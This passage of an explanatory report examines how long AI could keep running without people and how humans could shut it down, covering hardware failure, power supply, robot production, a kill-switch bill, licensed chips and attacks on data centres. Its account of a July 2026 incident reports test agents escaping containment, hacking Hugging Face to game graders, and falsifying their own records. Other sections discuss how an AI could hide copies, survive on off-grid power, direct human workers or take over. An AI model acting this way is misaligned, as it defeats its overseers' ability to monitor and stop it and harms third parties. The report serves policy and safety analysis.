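| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year (Meta) | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

At these rates, half the hardware would fail within roughly one to seven years. The rates probably overstate permanent losses, since a reset fixes some faults. But they leave out failures of the buildings and cooling, and one dead chip can disable a whole server. If each chip has a 9 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that all eight chips in a server survive the year is only 47 percent. Software can get around this by spreading a model over the healthy chips in several servers, as long as the network between them works.

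*SSH-Net* (2026) analyses records of 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer. About 22 percent of them had a failure in nearly seven years. This rate is hard to compare with Meta's, which looks far worse, because many of Titan's GPUs ran for only part of that period. Titan had room for only about 19,200 GPUs at once, and the full records cover more than 30,000. GPUs in the top part of each cabinet failed soonest because of the way the cooling worked, which suggests that an AI system could make its chips last longer by running them cooler.

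### If everyone vanished

If every person disappeared at once and left the machines on, most data centres would lose power long before their chips wore out.

The most detailed estimate of how quickly the power would fail comes from *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a column answering a reader's question on the American website The Straight Dope. In it, Una draws on months spent in power station control rooms. At coal plants, an operator has to respond to an alarm every one to three hours on average. Bulldozers also have to push coal onto the conveyors that feed the plant, and the plant's bunkers hold 8 to 24 hours' worth. Una expects many coal plants to shut down within 12 to 18 hours.

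Other power stations could run longer unattended, but most also depend on the grid. When one plant stops, the others have to make up the lost power or customers have to be disconnected. If neither happens in time, the remaining plants shut down to avoid damage. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of faults stopped more than 265 North American power plants within hours, even though operators were trying to contain it. Una expects scattered blackouts within four to six hours of people disappearing, and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within 24 hours.

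| Power source | How long it could run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre batteries | 5 to 15 minutes | They run down |
| Data centre diesel generators | One or two days at full load | Empty tanks |
| Coal plants | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, no coal |
| Gas plants | 1 to 3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear plants | A few days to a week | A fault, or the loss of the grid |
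| Hydroelectric plants | Days or weeks | A fault that nobody fixes |
| Wind turbines | Up to about three years | Missed servicing |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more | Usually the electronics, after 10 to 15 years |

The coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric figures come from Una. The wind figure comes from Randall Munroe, the author of the webcomic xkcd, as summarised by Summiz. Munroe says corrosion would stop geothermal plants after a few years. The figures for batteries, data centre generators and solar panels are typical values.

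Una wrote in the mid-2000s, when coal supplied half of American electricity. Gas, wind and solar have since largely replaced coal, which now supplies about a sixth. Newer controls need less attention, but gas plants still need pressure in the pipelines, and most wind and solar farms disconnect when the grid fails. National Geographic also expected American plants that burn fuel to shut down within 24 hours without people. Most of the world's AI activity would therefore probably end within the first day or two, except at sites with unusual power supplies.

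With some warning, operators could keep parts of the grid going for much longer. They could disconnect most customers and split the grid into islands, so that one failure would not bring down the rest. Una estimates that coal plants typically have 45 to 60 days of fuel in their yards, enough for six months or more at reduced output, and that nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling. These estimates assume that trained people keep working. An AI system with control of the switches might do some of their work, but it couldn't drive the bulldozers at the coal yard unless someone had automated them.

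### A small remnant

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone would also destroy what keeps it running, because people make and install its spare parts. Others reply that a surviving AI system would not need the whole grid. People use about 99.5 percent of the world's electricity for things other than AI. If people were gone, one dam or solar farm could power a small group of servers. The Hoover Dam produces about 400 megawatts on average, which could run 20,000 eight-chip servers and their cooling.

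A single eight-chip server, drawing 14 kW, is the simplest test of this reply. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about 20 percent of their maximum output on average, because of night, clouds and the angle of the sun, so running the server day and night takes

14 kW / 0.20 = 70 kW of panels

That is about 160 modern panels, covering somewhat more ground than a tennis court. To run through 16 hours with little or no sun, the server needs about 220 kilowatt-hours of batteries (14 kW × 16 hours), as much as three or four electric cars hold. With cooling, the system needs about 100 kW of panels and 320 kilowatt-hours of batteries.

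In theory, this works with average solar output, and the world already has enough panels for tens of millions of such servers. But bad weather can keep output below average for days. If the panels produced only a quarter of their usual output for five days, the server alone would fall about 1,260 kilowatt-hours short, nearly six times what its batteries hold. The AI system could survive this by shutting down and restarting when the sun returned, since its weights would still be on the drive.

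The hard part is connecting everything. Most solar farms would need rewiring to work without the grid. A skilled electrician could probably do that with common parts, but an AI system without hands couldn't. It would need a site that people had already built to run off the grid. A few exist, such as a small data centre with about 2,000 GPUs in Sparks, Nevada, that opened in 2025 and runs mainly on solar panels and used car batteries.

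After that, small problems would build up as dust covered the panels, pumps leaked and a fan seized. With no people or robots to make repairs, AI at such a site might last for months or a few years. A few capable robots could clean the panels and replace dead servers with ones from other data centres, where there would be millions of unused chips. The remnant might then last for decades, until batteries, electronics and stored chips had all decayed. At the rate of use measured in Hausfather's coding work, 100 servers would support about 5,000 agents, enough to do a lot of research in that time. The agents could design better robots or simpler chips, but they would still have to build them.

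### Self-sufficient AI

AI systems that survived on leftover chips would eventually run out of them and stop running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term self-sufficient AI for AI systems with enough machines and industry to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they could make room for more copies by making their software more efficient. Later they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, print chips on them, and construct buildings and power stations. Cotra adds that they would have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own factories, and perhaps protect themselves from rare dangers such as solar storms that damage power grids.

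By this definition, an AI system that could run a power station by controlling robots would still not be self-sufficient if people had never given it the robots. But Cotra expects that once AI can do every job in its own supply chain, companies will race to use it, and regulation, culture and construction will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never exist. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about how quickly progress in software will lead to progress in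 the physical world.

Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, poor reliability and thin profits slowed them down.

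### Hands, brains and repairs

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly. Lee sees the hardware, especially the hands, as a bigger obstacle than Cotra does. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

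Tesla's experience with its humanoid robot, Optimus, partly supports both views. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company blamed the latest delay on hands, durability and AI. Tesla had increased production about tenfold in a few months but was struggling to make the robots reliably, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there was no sense in selling a robot that breaks after a few weeks. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*, a Romanian report, adds that robot fingers have to survive millions of movements and, unlike human skin, don't heal. Tesla also plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots for intensive training, which suggests that it doesn't think it has solved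 the AI problem either.

Durability matters more in a world without people, because robots would have to repair each other. If a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it, repairs take up a fifth of all robot labour. If the repair takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing else. This burden is easy to overlook today because people do the repairs.

Lee concedes that robots may not need good hands. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines to suit clumsy hands, such as by adding bigger knobs, and the robots could still do a lot of work. Cotra asks whether a great hand is beyond current engineering or merely unprofitable. If someone could build one for 100 million dollars, mass production might bring the price down.

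### Counting robots

Most factory robots are fixed arms that repeat a few movements. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. That growth, about 7 percent a year from 2026, is far too slow to replace the world's industrial workers within ten years.

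There are far fewer humanoid robots, but their production is growing much faster. Estimates vary. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, 432 percent more than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports estimates of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

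Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* reports that Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoid robot installations in 2025. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* gives IDC's forecast of 750,000 shipments in 2030 and says the average price has fallen from $37,000 to $29,600. Most of these robots are still used for entertainment, research or collecting training data. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake these over the next five years.

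Cotra asked Lee whether he would accept a forecast that simply extended such a trend if everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough. The results of a forecast starting from 50,000 humanoids in 2026 depend heavily on how fast that number grows.

| If yearly production doubles every | Made in 2030 | Made in 2035 | Total made, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 800,000 | 26 million | 51 million |
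| Two years | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 3.7 million |

The faster trend roughly matches IDC's forecast for 2030. On that trend, manufacturers would have built tens of millions of robots by Cotra's ten-year date, though many of the early ones would have worn out. Lee agrees that production becomes fairly predictable once it takes off, but he doubts that it has, because few buyers will want a robot that needs frequent repairs. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

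Company targets are weak evidence for either of them. Musk wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, at around the time the first customers are supposed to receive their robots.

### What nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in workers' heads, such as which setting a worker in Taiwan uses to prevent a problem with a particular machine. AI Impacts notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

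Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is worth money, and that future AI may be able to learn the rest as a newcomer would, by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

TSMC's factory in Arizona shows that the knowledge can be transferred, though not easily. The company began construction in 2021, later delayed production because it lacked skilled workers, and brought in experienced people from Taiwan. The factory started making advanced chips in volume in late 2024. AI systems left without people would have no experienced workers to help them, though systems that had already worked in the factories for years might not need any. Lee's thought experiment is therefore most convincing about a disaster that happens soon, before AI has had much experience in the factories.

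Lee and Cotra also disagree about how profitable it would be to automate a chip factory. Lee thinks machines already do most of the routine work, so replacing the remaining staff would mainly save their salaries. Cotra expects a larger gain, because AI companies want many more chips than TSMC can make, and automation could make it easier to build new factories. This gives companies a strong motive to automate chipmaking, but not to automate every small supplier. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there are thousands of less profitable steps earlier in the supply chain. Cotra expects robots that can do many different jobs to handle those steps, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history at about the same time.

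Lee expects companies to choose cheaper, specialised machines instead. These would do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and a person would do the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or repairing it. Output could then grow enormously without AI ever becoming self-sufficient. A sharp rise in useful humanoid robots would therefore make Lee doubt his forecast. Cotra would also count specialised machines taking over more of the work as evidence against it.

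*The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, goes further than Lee and argues that even a superintelligence could not design a way around the chip supply chain. New chip factories cost 20 to 40 billion dollars each, and the blogger expects mass unemployment to destroy the consumer demand that ultimately pays for them. The argument about demand is weaker, because the largest technology companies plan to spend 725 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *The Machine Behind AI*. Demand from the AI industry might therefore pay for the factories even while consumers cut back.

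### How many people AI needs

AI could come to depend on fewer people without becoming fully self-sufficient. Cotra proposes tracking the number of people needed to sustain a given AI population. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. She would like to see a detailed count of the people, machines and power plants involved at every step, but nobody has done one.

A rough check suggests that her guess is reasonable. The semiconductor industry directly employs about two million people, and power stations, grids, fuel suppliers and equipment makers employ many millions more. AI uses a small share of the world's electricity but would probably need a larger share of the electricity workers, because a control room needs a full crew however little power its customers use. All these workers also need food, housing and doctors, and the people who provide those depend on other workers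 in turn.

The number of people needed also depends on how long the AI has to last and whether it has to grow. A few hundred people could probably run one data centre and one nearby dam for several years, using spare parts from elsewhere. Making new chips would take far more people.

Cotra thinks it matters whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Nobody could secretly control tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries. But if a few thousand were enough, an AI system trying to take over might be able to bribe, threaten or persuade them, or find enough volunteers. She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, while a few thousand people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras follow the AI's instructions for the rest. They would not have to be experts, because the AI would supply the knowledge.

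Lee accepts that AI could direct human workers like this a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers put up with it. But he thinks AI would need far more than thousands of them. People climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and deal with the unexpected in mines. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee isn't sure whether AI would need millions of workers or hundreds of millions.

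The number of people AI depends on could fall quickly if its designers tried to reduce it. They could build a simpler supply chain in one region, using older kinds of chips that need fewer suppliers. The AI would run more slowly and use more power, but it would depend on fewer people. Lee's objection applies best to an AI economy that copies the present one.

### Factories that build factories

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, their numbers could grow very quickly. In a 2025 essay on what they call an industrial explosion, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In their account, AI first directs human workers, making them more productive, and robots then gradually replace them.

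At current prices, a doubling time of a year is imaginable. A robot that costs $29,600 and does $6 worth of work an hour would produce slightly more than its price in a year if it worked 5,000 hours. But today's humanoids can't work that long without repairs, and the calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and chip factories that robots also depend on.

The slowest essential part of a robot economy would limit the growth of the rest. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. But if chip production took four years to double, it would grow less than sixfold in that time, leaving too few chips to run the additional robots. The AI would have to find a faster way to make chips or design robots that need less computing. Industry can double every year for a while, as American aircraft production did when it rose from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to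 96,000 in 1944. But the United States did this by taking workers and factories from other uses, and robots that already ran the whole economy could not do the same.

### Machines the size of bacteria

AI might also become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines that reproduce within hours and are made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines would not need quartz mines or ASML equipment. She thinks it is hard to be confident that this is very unlikely.

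Bacteria show that something microscopic can copy itself, and some do it in about 20 minutes. In 2016 a team led by the biologist Craig Venter made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. But the team had to put the artificial genome into an existing cell, which had the machinery to read it. To keep an AI running, a self-copying machine would also have to do useful computing, and bacteria do nothing close to the computing a large AI model needs.

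Scientists have argued for decades about more mechanical versions of the idea. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny assemblers that would build things molecule by molecule. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, objected that the assemblers' fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had not proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated molecules.

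Lee doesn't rule out that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way, but he thinks it might take decades because it could require an entirely different kind of technology from today's. Cotra expects systems far more intelligent than any human to make discoveries much faster. These systems could need fewer experiments, but they would still have to wait for the results of the ones they ran. People or robots would also have to keep the laboratory running until the new machines worked.

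## Cutting the power to an AI system on purpose

Most data centres would lose power within a day or two if everyone vanished, but people who want to stop an AI system don't have to wait for the grid to fail. In the easiest case, one company runs the system on servers it knows about and wants it off. Its staff set the servers to refuse new requests, then end the programs that run the model. Inference usually stops within minutes, and the AI can no longer answer questions or act. The staff don't need to cut the grid connection, which would be slower because someone would have to turn off the backup power too.

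Cutting the power on purpose, like an accidental outage, leaves the weights intact, along with anything the AI has saved to a file. To end the system for good, someone has to delete every copy of the weights. Companies are reluctant to do that because the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and investigators may need them as evidence.

A shutdown on 12 June 2026 came close to this easy case. Anthropic disputed whether two of its models should be switched off, but switching them off was simple. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected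 that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that the government should use a fair and transparent process set out in law. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

### More sites, more copies, more users

A leading model runs in many buildings at once, so its operator has to send the shutdown command to all of them. This is routine for copies the operator started, but a copy that an AI has started without permission is harder to find. A hundred eight-chip servers and their cooling draw about 2 megawatts, less than 0.2 percent of what the largest AI site uses, so nobody would spot them on the electricity meter. If the staff couldn't find the right servers, they would have to shut down the whole site and every other site the AI might have reached.

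Other people may also hold copies. A thief who has stolen the weights won't obey an order to stop, and the police would have to find the thief's computers before they could shut them down. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over the copies people have downloaded. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026, it ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Z.ai could not have switched that copy off. Developers also can't switch off the small models that people run on laptops.

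Shutting down a model does more harm when more people rely on it. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, turning it off could hurt people who have nothing to do with the danger, and cutting power to a whole district would add the harm of a blackout. If operators know which model is dangerous, they can limit the harm by moving customers to another one. Anthropic could do this in June because its other models kept working.

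### The July 2026 break-in

Even a perfect off switch is useless if nobody knows there is something to stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could break into software. It ran the tests without its usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

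| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test and decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After an internal system crashes, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and replace it. |
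| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain them. |
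| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading software worked so that they could fool it into passing them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

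OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't find out what they had done until twelve days after they returned to the internet, when the attack was long over. Wijk and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in activity on 12 July to a lack of useful results and to many agents, including all the main coordinators, reaching the end of their runs. According to OpenAI's first public account (2026), Hugging Face's security team had also detected the intruders and begun to shut them out.

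Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts checked. The changes were small, and the agents made them to deceive the grading software, not people. But investigators rely on the same records, so an AI that wanted to hide from its operators could falsify them too.

Replacing the compromised system on 5 July had not solved the problem either. OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the earlier message board existed, and within days those agents built another. Shutting a model down stops its activity but doesn't erase what it has learned, because that is stored in its weights.

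Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, it had trouble finding every copy. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and secured the weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version with little traffic. OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, but did not announce that it had deleted the model.

OpenAI has since restricted the connections between its research computers and the outside world and put high-risk agents in more isolated environments. It also monitors far more of the agents' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The company is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

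OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but people received the alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a similar failure could have more serious consequences at a bank or a hospital. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

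### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

In July all the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. An AI that had copied itself around the world would be much harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts for that case. Vermeer chose measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone.

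One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the AI's hardware. Vermeer estimates that each pulse would be near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, so the servers might survive while the power grid outside failed, leaving people without the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the launches for a first strike and might fire back.

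Shutting down the internet could keep the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. But the internet has no central switch, and most of the largest networks are probably based outside the United States. Vermeer thinks it might be easier to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its most important servers, and nine of them are American. However, many other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups might keep working for about a day, and the AI could use the addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even if the shutdown worked, the AI would still be running on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

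The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would spread to as many computers as possible and use up the processing power it needed, while others would find and delete it. These programs could run on whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But people might be unable to control a program independent enough to win. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still highly speculative.

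He finds none of the three reliable and concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. His paper leaves out cutting power to individual data centres because that is a local measure, but he suggests that authorities might choose it over a nuclear pulse if they knew where the AI was running. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that is already almost everywhere.

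### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law requires the developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It exempts systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. The department would have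 to consider both milder measures, such as slowing a system down or going back to an earlier version, and the risk that these measures could disrupt essential services.

The department could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but only if it determined that at least one of these things had happened:

- the AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
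- the AI did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- the AI hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- the AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Penalties could reach $2 million for each day a company broke the rules, or $20 million for each day it disobeyed an emergency order. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. It would have to preserve the weights, so a shutdown under this law would be reversible.

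The department could use an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, so it couldn't use one to prevent the first incident. The rival Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but would have to rely on a prediction.

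The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the July break-in and the June order against Anthropic, but the bill's text doesn't fit either case well.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons the bill might not cover the July incident. The agents were taking a test, and the model that did most of the damage was not available to customers. The bill excludes red-teaming, but it defines this as testing in "a controlled environment", and a government lawyer could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not one. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the incident still fell under the exclusion for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Read strictly, the revenue rule also leaves out any model released this year, because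 that model earned nothing last year, though regulators might treat a company's successive models as one technology. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the poor fit.

Even a law that clearly covered the incident wouldn't have stopped it, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack. In the Anthropic case, officials were apparently worried about what people might do with the model, which none of the bill's four conditions obviously covers.

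On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

Some critics think an off switch could itself cause a disaster, as the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. A hostile state that gained control of the switch could turn off a service millions of people need. An official could also order a shutdown on weak evidence, which Anthropic thinks happened in June. A rogue AI might target the switch as well. Vermeer warns that if people built a kill switch into the programs they sent against a rogue AI, the AI might find and use it. Axios reported that in July, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

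The bill limits some of these risks by leaving the shutdown switch with the company instead of giving the government one. Companies can already turn off the models they run, so attackers could target those controls even without the law. But a law that made shutdowns faster and easier would make a successful attack on the switch more damaging.

### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep running. Only the issuing authority could sign a licence, which would allow a certain amount of computing or a certain number of days. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. If an AI took over a data centre, the authority could refuse to renew the licences for the chips there. With 30-day licences whose expiry dates were spread evenly, the AI would lose half its chips after about 15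 days and the rest by day 30. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but then even a brief failure at the licensing office could shut down everyone else's chips too.

Intel has already sold server processors with extra features that owners could unlock by buying a licence, but it is much harder to build a licensing system that would withstand attack by a government or a very capable AI. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to anybody, and owners could try to tamper with their own chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in one of its chips. Foreign customers who distrusted licensed chips might buy unlicensed ones from another supplier.

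Licensing also wouldn't affect the millions of AI chips already in use, many of which could keep working for years. A more modest proposal is to have chips report their location. This would help the authorities find the buildings where they might need to cut the power, though it wouldn't stop an AI.

### Threats against other countries' data centres

A government may also want to stop an AI project in a country that won't cooperate. Supporters of a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction think states could deter each other from racing to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the world. If one state seemed close to succeeding, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert hacking and going as far as attacking its power supply or data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to race. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea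 that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

The war with Iran has shown that the physical part of this threat is realistic. The cloud consists of buildings with addresses, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Newswav's *How strikes by Iran on Amazon data hubs in UAE*. GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* describes the attack in the Emirates as the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre.

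Cloud companies usually protect customers by moving work to another building when one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. The attacks disrupted services including banking, payments and food delivery. It isn't clear whether any AI model stopped working. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

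The Gulf is within easy reach of Iranian drones, but a site in Indiana or western China would be much harder to hit. Bombing a site would destroy its chips but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and a company that had split its training among many sites could carry on at the others. Rivals would also have to judge when a project was getting too close to success, which would be hard because satellite images can show how many cooling towers a site has but not whether the company has found a better training method. If they struck too early, they might start a war, possibly with a nuclear power, over an AI that was never going to dominate anyone.

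*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a 2026 RAND report by Frelinger and Mueller, puts more emphasis on resilience. It recommends that the United States help its AI industry withstand shocks and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race. That would make the country less vulnerable to the kind of attack Iran carried out. But spare sites, private power stations and extra copies of the weights would also make it harder for outsiders to cut off an AI if its owner lost control of it or refused to shut it down.

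## Does needing people stop AI from killing them?

An AI with spare sites and private power stations would be hard to switch off, but people would still have to run those sites. According to the dependence argument, this gives even a hostile AI a reason to keep people alive. The argument goes like this:

1. AI needs electricity and working hardware.
2. Supplying them takes a great many people.
3. An AI able to kill everyone would know this.
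4. It would want to keep existing.
5. So it would not kill everyone until machines could do the work instead.

The first two steps are true today, and workers are scarce enough to slow the industry. According to CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added skilled labour to the list of things that could hold back American AI, alongside chips, money and electric power. The third and fourth steps are guesses about a kind of AI that nobody has built. If each of the first four steps had an independent 90 percent chance of holding in ten years, the chance of all four holding would be about 66 percent.

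### Suicide or partnership

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answered that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a world like today's, power stations and chip factories would stop running, so an AI that killed all humans would also destroy itself. This version of the argument assumes only that the AI is selfish and can think ahead, not that it is kind.

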